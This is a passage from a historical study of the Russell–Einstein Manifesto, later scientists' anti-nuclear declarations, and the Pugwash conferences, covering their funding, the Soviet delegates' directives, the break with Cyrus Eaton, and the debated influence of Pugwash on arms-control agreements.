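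Malenkov's rivals then made the subject harder to raise. *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), a transcript published by the Wilson Center, records their attack on him on 31 January. Khrushchev, the party leader, called Malenkov's statement theoretically incorrect. Molotov, the foreign minister, complained that Joliot-Curie had written the same "gibberish" about the destruction of humankind, and that the leader of the Italian communists had just repeated it. He argued that Marx had foretold the triumph of communism, so a communist could not admit that a war might end civilisation, and "no science" could justify saying so. In a text of 8 February, also published by the Wilson Center, the party called the statement "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". In March another Soviet leader, Kliment Voroshilov, dismissed talk of the end of civilisation as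 fairy tales.

By signing the manifesto that July, Joliot-Curie was therefore endorsing a view that Moscow had officially rejected. The Soviet position later softened. Khrushchev told a party congress in February 1956 that war was no longer inevitable. Bone reports that in September the Moscow magazine New Times printed an article by Russell against the use of nuclear weapons, with a critical reply by the physicist Pyotr Kapitza. Russell may have contributed to this change, but Khrushchev had other reasons for it, including the powerful hydrogen bomb that Soviet scientists had tested in November 1955.

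British officials had no doctrine to defend and acknowledged the danger in detail. In March 1955 a secret study led by William Strath, an official in the Cabinet Office, estimated that ten hydrogen bombs would kill about twelve million people in Britain, nearly a quarter of the population, and seriously injure four million more. Ministers had already decided to build a British hydrogen bomb and announced the decision in February 1955. Winston Churchill, then prime minister, told the House of Commons in March that the fear of mutual annihilation might keep the peace.

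Churchill and Russell agreed on how terrible a nuclear war would be but drew opposite conclusions. This is a problem for the view that statesmen only needed to grasp the danger, because a government that fully accepted the danger could treat it as a reason to own the bomb.

### Fallout or Russell?

Kraft and Sachse note that most historians take the Bravo test as the turning point for opposition to thermonuclear weapons. On 4 April 1954 the New York Times headed its weekly review "as bomb's destructiveness stirs the world", according to a clipping in Wayne State University's *Publications; Correspondence and Clippings*. Laurents reports that in Japan the price of fish halved overnight and police destroyed a thousand tons of fish that had got mixed with the *Lucky Dragon*'s catch. By August 1955 a petition against hydrogen bombs that began in a single Tokyo ward had more than thirty million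 signatures, and few of the signers can have needed the manifesto to alarm them.

Hahn changed his mind over the same period. In November 1953 he wrote that protests and appeals were obviously useless, because politics was stronger. By January 1955 he was drafting his radio talk. Kant links the change to the growing protest movement and to two German concerns: West Germany was about to rearm within NATO, and its physicists, whom the Allies had largely barred from nuclear research, wanted to show that their interest in the field was peaceful.

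The fallout scare prompted Russell to write the manifesto, so the two explanations overlap. Fallout may have caused the fear, while the manifesto gave scientists a way to express it. A poll that asked the same public the same question shortly before and shortly after July 1955 would help separate the two effects. If fallout alone changed opinion, views should have shifted after tests and accidents but not that July. Accounts of the manifesto's reception rely instead on newspapers and letters, which cannot settle the question.

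The next best evidence is the reasons scientists gave when they began to speak out. On 25 September 1955, eleven weeks after Caxton Hall, the association of German physical societies met in Wiesbaden and passed a resolution that welcomed both Russell's manifesto and the Mainau Declaration by name. The members said they felt obliged to warn against any misuse of their research. Such a public endorsement by a professional body would have been a bold step a few years earlier. The Mainau text, which the best-known scientists in Germany had signed, probably made it easier.

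### Mainau, Göttingen and Pauling

Scientists issued three other prominent warnings in the next two and a half years, and none of them simply followed Russell.

| Statement | Date | Signatories | Main demand | Link to Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto | 9 July 1955 | 11 | Governments should settle disputes peacefully, and scientists should hold a conference | |
| Mainau Declaration | 15 July 1955 | 18 at first, later 52 | All nations should renounce force as a last resort | His 1954 broadcast encouraged Born to propose a joint warning |
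| Göttingen Declaration | 12 April 1957 | 18 | West Germany should do without nuclear weapons | Only Born signed both |
| Pauling's petition | May 1957 to January 1958 | More than 9,000 | An international agreement to stop nuclear tests | Pauling had signed the manifesto |

The Mainau Declaration owed something to Russell's broadcast, "Man's Peril", but not to the manifesto. On 1 February 1955 Born wrote to Hahn about the broadcast and the joint statement he had proposed to Russell. Hahn replied that he had drafted his own article before the letter came. Born wrote the first version of the declaration, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wrote the final one. An account on Google Arts & Culture instead credits Heisenberg, saying he was inspired by a visit from the humanitarian doctor Albert Schweitzer in 1954. Kant's letters make Born and Hahn the more likely instigators, though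 Heisenberg took part in the discussions.

More people signed the Mainau text later. Kant counts 51 signatories after a year but prints 52 names, which is also the total in the Max Planck Society's *Science's appeal against war*. They include Adrian, Pauli and Urey, who had all refused to sign Russell's text. One reason Adrian and Urey gave was that everyone already knew the facts. The Mainau text contained no new facts either, so the lack of them cannot have been a decisive objection to signing a warning.

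They may have preferred the other signatories. Hahn had kept Joliot-Curie and Powell off the first list to avoid any suspicion of communist influence. But in 1956 he did his best to bring in Joliot-Curie, who eventually signed, as did Powell, so Urey's name ended up beside those of the Western communists he had told Russell he disliked. Perhaps the manifesto had made such company more acceptable, but two meetings in Geneva in 1955 may also have helped. The heads of government of the four powers met there in July, and scientists from both sides attended the United Nations conference on atomic energy in August. Governments had arranged both meetings, and neither depended on Russell.

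The Göttingen Declaration had a local cause. In November 1956 fourteen West German physicists wrote privately to Franz Josef Strauss, the defence minister, about reports that the government was considering nuclear weapons for its army. After meeting him in January, they agreed to say nothing publicly for the time being. On 5 April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told the press that tactical atomic weapons should be treated like conventional ones. Weizsäcker drafted a reply, Hahn recruited most of the signatories, and they gave it to the press on a Friday so that people would read it over the weekend, before the government could answer.

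The Göttingen Eighteen said they had no concrete proposals for the great powers. In the English text from the University of Göttingen, they grant that fear of the hydrogen bomb helps keep the peace, but they don't think it will do so reliably for long. They asked West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind, and promised that none of the eighteen would help make, test or use one.

Five days later Adenauer, Strauss and two generals met five of the signatories for several hours. That evening Adenauer wrote to the federal president that the "revolt of the atomic scientists" had been very unpleasant at home and abroad. The declaration started a large public campaign, but in July 1958 Born wrote that the fight against nuclear arms for the West German army seemed lost.

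Pauling's petition was more a response to fallout than to Russell's manifesto. In May 1957 he began collecting scientists' signatures for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, because their fallout damaged people's health and would harm children not yet born. Schweitzer had broadcast an appeal against tests three weeks earlier. Pauling delivered his petition to the United Nations in January 1958 with more than nine thousand names, including those of Born, Hahn and Heisenberg. Russell's manifesto was a general warning against war signed by a few famous people, and it had not asked for a test ban.

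### What happened to Pauling

Pauling had as much scientific standing as anyone on Russell's list, but he still suffered for the petition. In June 1957 President Eisenhower remarked that scientists outside their own field were joining the argument over tests, and that it looked almost like an organised affair. In 1958 Pauling gave up the chairmanship of his division at the California Institute of Technology, under pressure over his politics. In 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee summoned him and demanded the names of the people who had helped to collect the signatures. He refused because he feared reprisals against them. He risked prison for contempt of Congress, but the senators did not cite him. The same subcommittee published a hostile report on Pugwash in 1961.

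Pauling's left-wing politics made him unusually vulnerable, and the State Department had refused him a passport before the manifesto existed. A more cautious scientist might have signed his petition without trouble, as thousands did. But Pauling had also signed Russell's manifesto, and doing so gave him no visible protection when he moved from a general warning to opposing something the American government was doing.

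Newer campaigners also met with suspicion. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in the United States in November 1957, repeatedly turned down approaches from the World Peace Council. But when it placed a full-page advertisement against the 1958 tests, Time ran a sceptical report headlined "How Sane the SANE?". Wittner treats SANE and the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as part of the response to the manifesto, but both began more than two years after it. Bone offers a more convincing reason for their success. In 1956 Khrushchev's revelations about Stalin and the Soviet invasion of Hungary drove many members out of the Western communist parties, and the World Peace Council discredited itself by refusing to condemn the invasion. Independent campaigners could then use the word "peace" with less fear of being taken for a communist front.

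By 1955 Western scientists could meet Soviet scientists, but doing so still put their reputations at risk. In August Russell addressed a conference in London that a Soviet delegation attended. That same month Muller, who had signed both the manifesto and the Mainau Declaration, refused to organise the American side of the conference Russell wanted, explaining that opinion in the United States would "cast suspicion upon scientists" who took part as individuals in a meeting with delegates from communist countries. Rotblat recalled that the Westerners who went were indeed branded communists or dupes by critics.

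### How eminent names could help

The obvious reason to collect famous scientists' signatures is that people believe experts, and Russell relied on this when he appealed to the best-informed authorities. But few of the eleven signatories had any special knowledge of fallout, and the expert opinion he cited came mostly from people he did not name. Eisenhower complained that scientists were speaking outside their field. This was unfair to some of Pauling's signatories, who included geneticists, but it was easy to say about any list of Nobel laureates.

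The Mainau Declaration also shows that Nobel Prizes achieve little by themselves. It had twice as many laureates as the manifesto and a very similar message, yet Kant finds that it drew a weak response. He thinks Russell had prepared his press campaign better, while Hahn's group expected the declaration to spread on its own and by September had still not sent it to all the other laureates. Russell also had Einstein's support. Weizsäcker had worried in April that the declaration would come too late, after several similar texts.

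Inside knowledge seems to have counted for more when the government needed the people who had it. Most of the physicists who wrote to Strauss in 1956 belonged to the working group that advised the government on nuclear physics, and Hahn was a vice-chairman of the commission above it. When they said they would not work on a bomb, they were withholding expertise that Adenauer might want. Theirs was the only statement in the table that got its signatories a meeting with a head of government within the week. But some of the eighteen soon decided that their part in West German nuclear research required them to stay neutral, and they withdrew from further protests.

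The signatories' range of political views helped with some audiences and hurt with others. Russell lost Hahn's signature because of it, although Hahn noted on 12 July 1955 that the two appeals had roughly the same content. In Moscow, a communist signatory helped. Molotov told the Central Committee that the leadership had hesitated to publish Joliot-Curie's "gibberish", but then printed all of it to avoid putting him in an uncomfortable position. Because of who had made the claim, Soviet leaders let their public read it even though they considered it false. This is rare direct evidence that eminence had an effect, although Joliot-Curie was a political ally and had not persuaded them.

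Large numbers protected signatories more than organisers. The senators pursued Pauling, who ran the petition, and wanted the names of his helpers, while the list of signatories was already public. Numbers could also make a warning harder to dismiss. In 1958 Hahn advised Born against a statement by just the two of them and Max von Laue, another elderly laureate. He wrote that people would say three ossified old scholars could not accept modern developments, while the younger ones evidently had accepted them.

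Muller's letter to Russell suggests that in America a scientist's relations with the government mattered more than his fame. Muller wrote that the conference would need as many Westerners as possible like Arthur Compton, "who are regarded with favor by the leading political powers of their own ...". Compton had won a Nobel Prize for physics, as had several of the people on Russell's list, but he had also directed the Chicago branch of the Manhattan Project, which made people in Washington unlikely to call him a dupe.

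## How did the Pugwash conferences work, and how did they keep their credibility?

The manifesto called on scientists to meet at a conference, but Russell had no money to pay for one. Four days after the press conference at Caxton Hall, Cyrus Eaton, a steel and railway magnate in Cleveland, Ohio, offered to finance the conference if the scientists held it at his lodge in Pugwash, the Canadian village he came from. He was turning the lodge into a retreat for intellectuals. The Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer, on condition that they met in Monte Carlo. According to Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* (2020), Russell and his colleagues accepted neither offer because they wanted money without conditions.

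They preferred India, where Nehru was keen to host them, and sent invitations for a meeting in New Delhi in the winter of 1956–57. Russell cancelled the meeting after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising began. He wrote to Eaton that November and found that the offer still stood. Russell and Rotblat accepted it, but insisted on keeping the conference strictly separate from Eaton's other activities.

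### Pugwash, July 1957

The conference ran from 7 to 10 July 1957. It had 22 official participants from ten countries: Australia, Austria, Britain, Canada, China, France, Japan, Poland, the Soviet Union and the United States. About 70 per cent were physicists, and several had worked on the Manhattan Project. Four of the manifesto's signatories attended: Muller, Powell, Rotblat and Yukawa.

The official count of 22 participants is one too low because it omits Burhop, the left-wing physicist who had negotiated with Russell on Joliot-Curie's behalf. He, Rotblat and Russell agreed to leave him out so that the meeting would look closer to the political centre than it was. The list Rotblat published in 2001 comes to 23, counting Burhop but not Eaton or the Soviet interpreter. The usual description of the participants as scientists is also a little loose, since they included a Harvard law professor,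 David Cavers, and a psychiatrist, Brock Chisholm, who had been the first head of the World Health Organization.

The participants followed the agenda that Rabinowitch and Rotblat had drawn up by 1955. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, he wrote, the participants broadly agreed on the main points, because they knew each other's research and trusted each other's integrity. Their statement called for an end to the arms race and for a system of arms control, including a suspension of bomb tests. It also repeated the manifesto's largest demand, that nations should aim to abolish war and "even the threat of war".

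Later accounts often credit the setting for the success of the early meetings, and Eaton largely created that setting. He had already held closed discussions at the lodge, mixed with croquet, boating and fireside talk, and some meals were served in a converted lobster-packing shed. Russell recalled accepting the offer partly because Eaton had run similar conferences.

### Private but not secret

The participants agreed to continue and left the arrangements to a Continuing Committee of five: Russell as chairman, Powell and Rotblat from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States and Skobeltzyn from the Soviet Union. In 1958 the committee grew to nine, with three members from each of the three nuclear powers. From 1962 it also had members from eastern and western Europe and from India.

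This small group ran Pugwash. It chose the place and the programme, and invited the guests, usually on personal recommendation. An invitation one year did not guarantee another. Pugwash had no written constitution or formal members. Kraft and Sachse write that the committee carefully engineered this informality. It even set aside small rooms at the conference hotels for impromptu talks.

Participants represented only themselves. The committee kept journalists out, and nobody was to reveal outside the room who had said what. Scientists could therefore try out a compromise without committing their governments to it or having it reported in the next day's newspapers. When reporters pestered participants for interviews at the 1959 conference in Baden, near Vienna, the organisers coined the phrase "private but not secret". They sent the proceedings to heads of government and everyone who had attended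 a conference, but not to the press.

Rotblat and Rabinowitch proposed three types of meeting. Type A would be large and would address resolutions to the whole world. Type B would be a smaller meeting where scientists could clarify their own thinking about the social effects of science. Type C would be smaller still and would take up immediate political problems to influence governments. They polled a small sample of British and American scientists, who favoured types B and C about equally and had little interest in type A. When the committee met in London in December 1957, the physicist Leo Szilard, who was not a member, argued forcefully for type C, while Rabinowitch preferred type B. After two days of heated debate, the committee decided to alternate between types B and C. In time, type B became the annual conference and type C became a series of workshops, up to ten a year.

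Sachse's account of the first six conferences shows how much the organisers relied on Eaton while they worked out these formats.

| Conference | Place | Who paid or hosted | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1957 | Pugwash, Canada | Eaton | General discussion of nuclear dangers |
| Spring 1958 | Lac Beauport, Canada | Eaton | Small and private, on the stalled disarmament talks |
| September 1958 | Kitzbühel and Vienna, Austria | Austrian public funds, plus about $24,000 in donations, $10,000 of it from Eaton | Large, with a public closing session |
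| Summer 1959 | Baden, Austria | Held without Eaton's money or staff | Small, with heated sessions on a test ban |
| August 1959 | Pugwash, Canada | Eaton | Biological and chemical weapons |
| November–December 1960 | Moscow | Soviet hosts | Private, with future advisers to Kennedy present |

### The Vienna Declaration

The 1958 conference in Austria was the committee's main attempt to reach the public. Nearly 10,000 people gathered in Vienna's city hall to hear speeches by ten scientists, including Russell, and Pugwash issued the Vienna Declaration, a six-page statement of its principles. The declaration said that wars must end and discussed the arms race, the likely results of a world war and the hazards of bomb tests. The last three of its seven sections covered scientific cooperation between countries, the use of technology for peaceful purposes and the responsibilities of scientists.

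According to the declaration, countries could reduce their arms only if they trusted each other, and they did not yet. Scientists could help to build that trust because they easily found "a common basis of understanding" across national and political differences. Kraft and Sachse call claims like this indispensable myths. Delegates argued along national lines at every conference, as the leaders knew they would. But the idea of a common scientific language gave people from hostile countries a reason to meet and to come back after a bad session.

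Thousands of scientists endorsed the declaration. Soviet and Chinese newspapers reported it in detail, but it attracted little notice in the West, and Eaton drew attention away from the scientists by speaking to the press at every opportunity in Vienna. In a survey of 35,000 scientists, most of the Westerners who answered wanted small conferences or study groups, while the Soviet respondents overwhelmingly wanted large open meetings to influence public opinion. The Soviet answers are weak evidence of what scientists there privately thought, because the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the survey in that country. The response rate there was 83 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent in the West.

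After Vienna the committee relied mostly on private meetings, and Pugwash grew steadily. By 1962 people from 25 countries had attended, and by 1967 about 430 scientists had been to at least one conference. Pugwash had about thirty national groups by the early 1970s, which had some freedom but reported to the committee every year.

### The Soviet delegates

Participants were supposed to represent only themselves, but Soviet delegates usually had written directives to promote the party line. The governing board of the Soviet Academy of Sciences issued these before a conference, as *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020) found from the records of the Soviet Pugwash group. The party's Central Committee also had to approve the delegation. In 1957 the committee sent three scientists and Vladimir Pavlichenko, who was officially an interpreter but also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet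 security service.

This control began before the first conference. Skobeltzyn answered Russell's draft manifesto in June 1955, after party leaders cleared his reply. He was cautiously positive but wanted a meeting to edit the text. Russell published without holding one, and Lüscher thinks this may partly explain why no Soviet scientist signed.

The chemist Aleksandr Topchiev led the Soviet delegations. He had been a party member since 1932 and was vice-president and chief scientific secretary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began, he visited Russell in Wales to discuss the planned conference. Russell asked what he thought of the uprising. By his own account, Topchiev replied that he could hardly say, because he couldn't get Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other.

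Under the twelve-page directives for Lac Beauport, Topchiev's group was to press for a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to tests, and to open with a statement about Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the previous autumn. Sputnik showed that Soviet rockets could in principle reach any country, so mentioning it made the call for disarmament sound more urgent and slightly threatening. The delegates were also to say that nuclear energy endangered health only when it was used for weapons.

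Rotblat's description of these scientists was much more flattering: he wrote that the Academy sent its best people, who "were not afraid to speak their mind" even when they disagreed with official policy. The directives do not disprove this, since they record what delegates were supposed to say, not what they said. But at the 1960 Moscow conference, the Soviet delegation's proposals fully matched its instructions from the party. Rotblat's description is easier to believe of private talks, such as a walk with a trusted Western colleague while Pavlichenko was elsewhere.

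Topchiev's reports home also need careful reading. A month after the first conference, he told the Academy's leaders that there had been fierce political disagreements, especially with the Americans, but he gave no details, and Rotblat remembered broad agreement. Topchiev added that scientists with different political convictions could still find a common language. Lüscher points out that Topchiev had to assure his superiors that he had conceded nothing and give them a reason to allow another meeting. Both claims served these purposes, so the report is a poor guide to the mood at the conference.

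The Soviet delegates were nevertheless worth meeting because they were close to power. They could hardly criticise their government, but some of what they heard went straight to Khrushchev. Few of the Western scientists, who could criticise their governments freely, could get a hearing from a head of government. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born American physicist who took part, thought that Soviet delegates always stood for their government's positions, and he saw this as an advantage because of their closeness to power.

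One small result is easy to trace. Edward Teller, the physicist often called the father of the American hydrogen bomb, had a mother and sister in communist Hungary. Szilard raised their case with Soviet scientists at Lac Beauport, and the Kremlin let both women emigrate to the United States. At the same conference he suggested unofficial disarmament talks among ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists, and Topchiev promoted the idea in Moscow.

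### Eaton's case for speaking out

Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences, and his office did much of the work. His assistant Betty Royon ran the secretariat. At Lac Beauport she and Patricia Lindop, a young British radiobiologist, worked through the night to circulate each day's proceedings, and processed nearly a thousand pages. Rotblat thought the Baden conference was less effective than the others, and blamed poor organisation.

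Eaton wanted to be an active patron. He believed that too many statesmen were "swashbucklers", and that scholars, writers and business leaders had to overcome the division of the world because governments had failed to. His plan included more than scientists, and after the first conference he encouraged humanist organisations to work with Pugwash on a meeting of philosophers, historians and theologians. In 1958 he told the American scientists at Pugwash that they should mobilise their colleagues to "raise their voices boldly and loudly" against the arms race.

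In a television interview in May 1958, Eaton compared the surveillance of Americans by the FBI and similar agencies with that of the Gestapo, and said the American system was more extensive. He called for the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to be dismissed and for communist China to be recognized. That September he visited Khrushchev and published an article on the front page of *Pravda*. When Khrushchev proposed universal disarmament at the United Nations in September 1959, Eaton telegraphed the members of the Continuing Committee to suggest that they endorse the plan immediately.

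Rabinowitch answered that Pugwash needed "self-restraint in public statements", above all when a statement might seem to support one side in the Cold War. He argued that it could bring scientists from both sides together only if it showed this restraint. He told Russell that political pronouncements would get brief publicity but not significantly change events. He also thought Khrushchev's plan was unrealistic, and that disarmament would become possible only after the kind of cooperation Pugwash was trying to build.

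Rabinowitch had set out the choice more frankly in a letter to Rotblat that May. He wrote that Pugwash had two aims. The first was to rouse scientists and influence world opinion, and for that it could ignore "people's suspicions about our respectability". The second was to provide an indirect channel between governments, and for that "the trust of the 'establishments' is indispensable". He thought the channel mattered much more, and he wanted to invite people such as Anthony Buzzard, a retired British admiral, and Amrom Katz of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He added that the private meetings could do very well without the "Powells" and "Paulings", although Powell and Pauling had both signed the manifesto.

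Eaton could fairly reply that the movement had begun with a widely publicised statement. The Washington establishment was also not yet listening in 1959, so Rabinowitch was asking colleagues to give up publicity for influence they did not have. But Eaton risked much less than they did by speaking out. The House Committee on Un-American Activities announced that it would summon him over the television interview. He looked forward to appearing, but the summons never came. Most newspapers that covered the quarrel defended his right to criticise the FBI. Pauling, a professor, had to give up his chairmanship in the same year.

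### The break with Eaton

The committee's American members had an immediate reason to get rid of Eaton, whose patronage was now keeping other patrons away. Early in 1960 the Ford Foundation refused to pay for a planned conference in India because it considered Pugwash too political and had the impression that Eaton was already providing enough money.

That May, Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris after the Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane. Before flying on to East Berlin, he waited at the airport for Eaton and his wife to land, gave her his bouquet and chatted with them for twenty minutes in front of the cameras. The same month, the Soviet Union announced that Eaton had won the Lenin Peace Prize. Bertrand Russell's wife, Edith, was meanwhile furious that Eaton's office had called him the founder of the movement in the proceedings it prepared for one conference. She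 asked Rotblat to send every participant a correction.

The committee discussed Eaton for much of a three-day meeting in June. Its Western members were afraid of being identified with him and even more afraid of making an enemy of him. Topchiev thought they were exaggerating. Skobeltzyn remarked that if Eaton misrepresented the conferences, so did the committee, which presented them as meetings of scientists when this "was not strictly true in all cases". The members considered changing the name to the Russell–Einstein Union of Scientists, among other options, but put off a decision. They agreed to remove Royon as secretary to protect their reputation in America. Her replacement for the Moscow conference was to be Pavlichenko, who worked for the KGB.

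On 13 September 1960 United Press International quoted Eaton as saying that his "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and the two other American members, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied with a letter to leading newspapers. They wrote that scientists had started and directed the conferences, that Eaton had only provided money and hospitality, and that in future he could attend as a guest but not as a sponsor. They also denied his explanation for the choice of Moscow. Every earlier conference had been in the West, and Soviet colleagues had offered to host the next one.

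In June the committee had also decided on "writing a true history of Pugwash", and Rotblat published one in 1962. He traced a direct line from the atomic scientists of 1945 to the manifesto and the first conference. He presented Eaton as one of several possible funders, who had promised to stay anonymous, and left out Eaton's earlier retreats. The basic facts were right. Russell had called for the conference without Eaton, and scientists had set the agenda. But Rotblat wrote the book partly to solve a reputation problem, and his later accounts, which many writers have relied on, follow the same outline. He wrote little in them about the people who made Pugwash look less scientific or less neutral.

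### Was Pugwash a Soviet front?

American conservatives attacked both Eaton and the scientists. In 1958 the broadcaster Fulton Lewis Jr. accused Eaton of paying for a conference that spread Soviet propaganda, and the *American Mercury* magazine implied that most of the scientists were communist sympathisers. In 1959 Robert Welch's *American Opinion* called the meetings "Hogwash Conferences".

The most official attack came in May 1961, when the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a study claiming that communists had exploited Pugwash. The study devoted twelve pages to Eaton and much less space to the other scientists. The subcommittee accused Eaton of strong sympathy for Soviet policies and blamed Russell for the conferences' anti-American tone. The break with Eaton had come too late to keep him out of the study, and Russell, whose anti-communism had once protected the manifesto,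 was now a target. The accusation lasted for decades. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, cite a hostile *Wall Street Journal* article from October 1995, the month Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize, and add that Soviet hawks accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism.

The critics were right that Soviet leaders used the conferences. In August 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that scientists' opinions carried weight with the public and that the party should take advantage of this. The Central Committee ordered a press campaign about Pugwash and a large conference against nuclear weapons. Within weeks, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement supporting their government's latest proposal on tests, and more than 2,000 scientists and scholars had met in Moscow. The opening speaker at that meeting was happy to report that Soviet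 scientists agreed with their government.

Moscow directed only its own delegates, so Pugwash was not a front organisation. The committee did not take up Eaton's suggestion to endorse Khrushchev's disarmament plan. It also refused to send delegates to a world congress on disarmament that the Soviet government planned to hold in Moscow in 1960. Topchiev formally presented the invitation, and a few members were inclined to accept because Pugwash also wanted nuclear disarmament. Rotblat objected that the congress was obvious propaganda and would discredit Pugwash in the West, and he eventually won the argument. He wrote that Topchiev took him aside afterwards and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. Only Rotblat tells this story, but it fits Topchiev's position, since he had to deliver his government's request but also needed Pugwash to remain acceptable to the Americans.

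### How London and Washington came round

The British government at first dismissed the conferences as communist front gatherings and was still undecided about them in 1959. It then asked Cockcroft, the physicist who had helped restrain the Atomic Scientists' Association, to put together a scientifically strong and politically reliable team for the Moscow conference. By 1962 the Foreign Office was supporting the conferences in Cambridge and London and trying to influence who went and what they said.

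The committee had planned the Moscow conference for April 1960, but too few suitable Americans accepted. It wanted people whom their own governments respected, as Muller had requested in 1955, and enough of them to match a distinguished Soviet delegation. Rotblat postponed the meeting to September. During the summer, the presidential election campaign made the Americans more nervous, and several withdrew. Jerome Wiesner, an electronics specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, travelled to London to explain to Topchiev that his American colleagues were afraid of attacks at home. The committee postponed the conference again, until after the election.

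The delay helped the organisers. John F. Kennedy won the election in November, and Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow went to Moscow a few weeks later. Both became advisers to the new president, and Sachse describes their Moscow talks as the first contact between the future administration and the Soviet government. Bethe and George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, came to later conferences, as did the political scientist Henry Kissinger. The Senate study attacking the meetings appeared the following May, but the damage was limited because the president's own advisers had attended them.

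It is hard to know how much the committee's caution achieved. Its members had worked for two years to win over the American government and had removed Eaton as an obstacle, but Kennedy's administration was also more open to such contacts and might have used Pugwash even if Eaton had still been paying for it. The caution mattered most for the individual scientists, who had to decide whether to go to Moscow before they knew who would win the election.

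Rotblat wrote that Western governments, once they thought Pugwash was genuine, "in turn tried to use us for their purposes". In the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisory board members of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. The Americans were much freer than Topchiev, but those closer to power were less able to act as private individuals.

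### What acceptance cost

The manifesto had asked governments to renounce war, but within a few years Pugwash was mostly discussing how to limit particular weapons and check that each side kept its promises. Rotblat explained that the danger was immediate, and that limited treaties, such as the one banning most nuclear tests, could slow the arms race. Pugwash did not publish its first study of a world without nuclear weapons until 1993, after the Cold War.

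The wish to be respectable only partly explains this change. Rabinowitch distrusted the Soviet government and sincerely thought immediate disarmament was impossible, and by 1958 most Western participants agreed with him. The belief was also convenient, because American officials could discuss arms control without embarrassment. Soviet leaders had called for "complete nuclear disarmament" so often that those officials treated the phrase as propaganda.

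In the 1960s, American and Soviet delegates took nuclear deterrence as the starting point for their discussions. Japanese participants objected because they, like the Japanese public, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Evangelista notes that the Soviet delegates had not accepted the logic of deterrence at first either, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them, particularly about missile defence. The Americans were therefore using Pugwash, which had set out to question governments' thinking, to teach their own side's strategic theory to the Soviets.

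Pugwash did not consistently restrict itself to scientists. When the humanists proposed a joint programme, the committee offered only to exchange a few delegates. In 1965 Rabinowitch still argued that Pugwash should consist entirely of natural scientists, because its power came from harmony among the world's scientists. Yet the conferences had already admitted Rostow and Kissinger, neither of whom was a natural scientist. In practice, non-scientists with access to a government could get in more easily than philosophers or historians without it.

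The same preference worked against some of the scientists who had made Pugwash possible. While preparing for the 1960 Moscow conference, committee members thought Pauling, who was facing a possible contempt charge over his petition, would bring unfavourable publicity and should stay away. Topchiev twice asked the committee for a message of solidarity with Pauling, and it declined. Russell gradually withdrew as he joined the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's public protests, and the people running the conferences came to see him, Pauling and Szilard as troublesome.

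Pugwash also gave up most of its public audience. By June 1960 outsiders were complaining that few people beyond a small circle knew much about it. Lodovica Clavarino, a reviewer in the 2019 forum, writes that few citizens or scholars had heard of Pugwash or Rotblat before they won the Nobel Prize in 1995, partly because the participants had so often chosen to work without publicity.

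## Did the Pugwash back channel help to bring about the test ban and other agreements?

Governments negotiated over at least one idea that came from Pugwash participants, which was to use sealed seismic stations to help police a ban on underground nuclear tests. But the treaty that Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed in August 1963 did not cover underground tests, so the stations were not needed. Pugwash may well have helped to keep the test-ban talks going, but nobody has shown that the treaty would have failed without it. The claim that Pugwash helped to bring about several other agreements rests mainly on the word of people who took part.

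### Conversations that left few records

To credit Pugwash with a treaty, a historian has to show that events would have gone differently without it. Evidence that scientists discussed an idea before governments adopted it isn't enough, because officials and their advisers were often discussing the same idea. A convincing case needs documents showing who raised the proposal, who carried it home, and which official changed position because of it.

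Pugwash left few such papers. Its meetings were confidential, and Kraft and Sachse add that the organisers preferred to settle sensitive business in person or by telephone. The Continuing Committee's minutes are often little more than lists of agenda points. Many government records on nuclear policy remain classified, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the lack of an institutional archive among the obstacles. Soviet files were closed during the Cold War, but the political scientist Matthew Evangelista later gained access to papers of the Academy of Sciences, the party's Central Committee and the foreign ministry in Moscow, and used them in a 1999 book.

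Kraft and Sachse find Pugwash's influence so hard to measure that they would rather study what Pugwash meant to the people in it. They also suggest that its long life is a sign of its usefulness, but longevity is a poor test. In *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* (1987), the physicist Frank Barnaby wrote that most international institutions do their original job well for ten or fifteen years and then decline, and that the successful ones linger longest. He thought Pugwash was an example.

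One participant, Donald Brennan, did write down what happened in private. Brennan, an American strategist at the Hudson Institute, attended the two conferences held in England in the late summer of 1962. His *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) describes a lunch with a Soviet general, Nikolai Talensky, which Kissinger joined for part of the time. Soviet officials objected that foreign inspectors would reveal where their missiles were. Brennan suggested making the missiles mobile and delaying the inspectors' messages, so that a missile would have moved before an enemy could use the information. Talensky did not seem to follow, but he took the scrap paper with him.

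Brennan had more success with Lev Artsimovich, a fusion physicist. Brennan sketched a nuclear weapon with a combination lock that only a distant headquarters could open, which would stop a local commander from firing it without orders. Within a minute, Artsimovich pointed out that the headquarters would become an attractive target. He too took the drawings home. Brennan thought the lock was new to Artsimovich, but did not expect the idea about inspectors to come up in the official disarmament talks in Geneva any time soon.

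These notes show that ideas passed from Americans to well-placed Soviet scientists. What happened to those ideas next is hard to trace, because even if Soviet engineers later fitted such locks, a historian would still need to find out whether they had seen Artsimovich's sketch, copied the Americans by some other route, or thought of the idea themselves.

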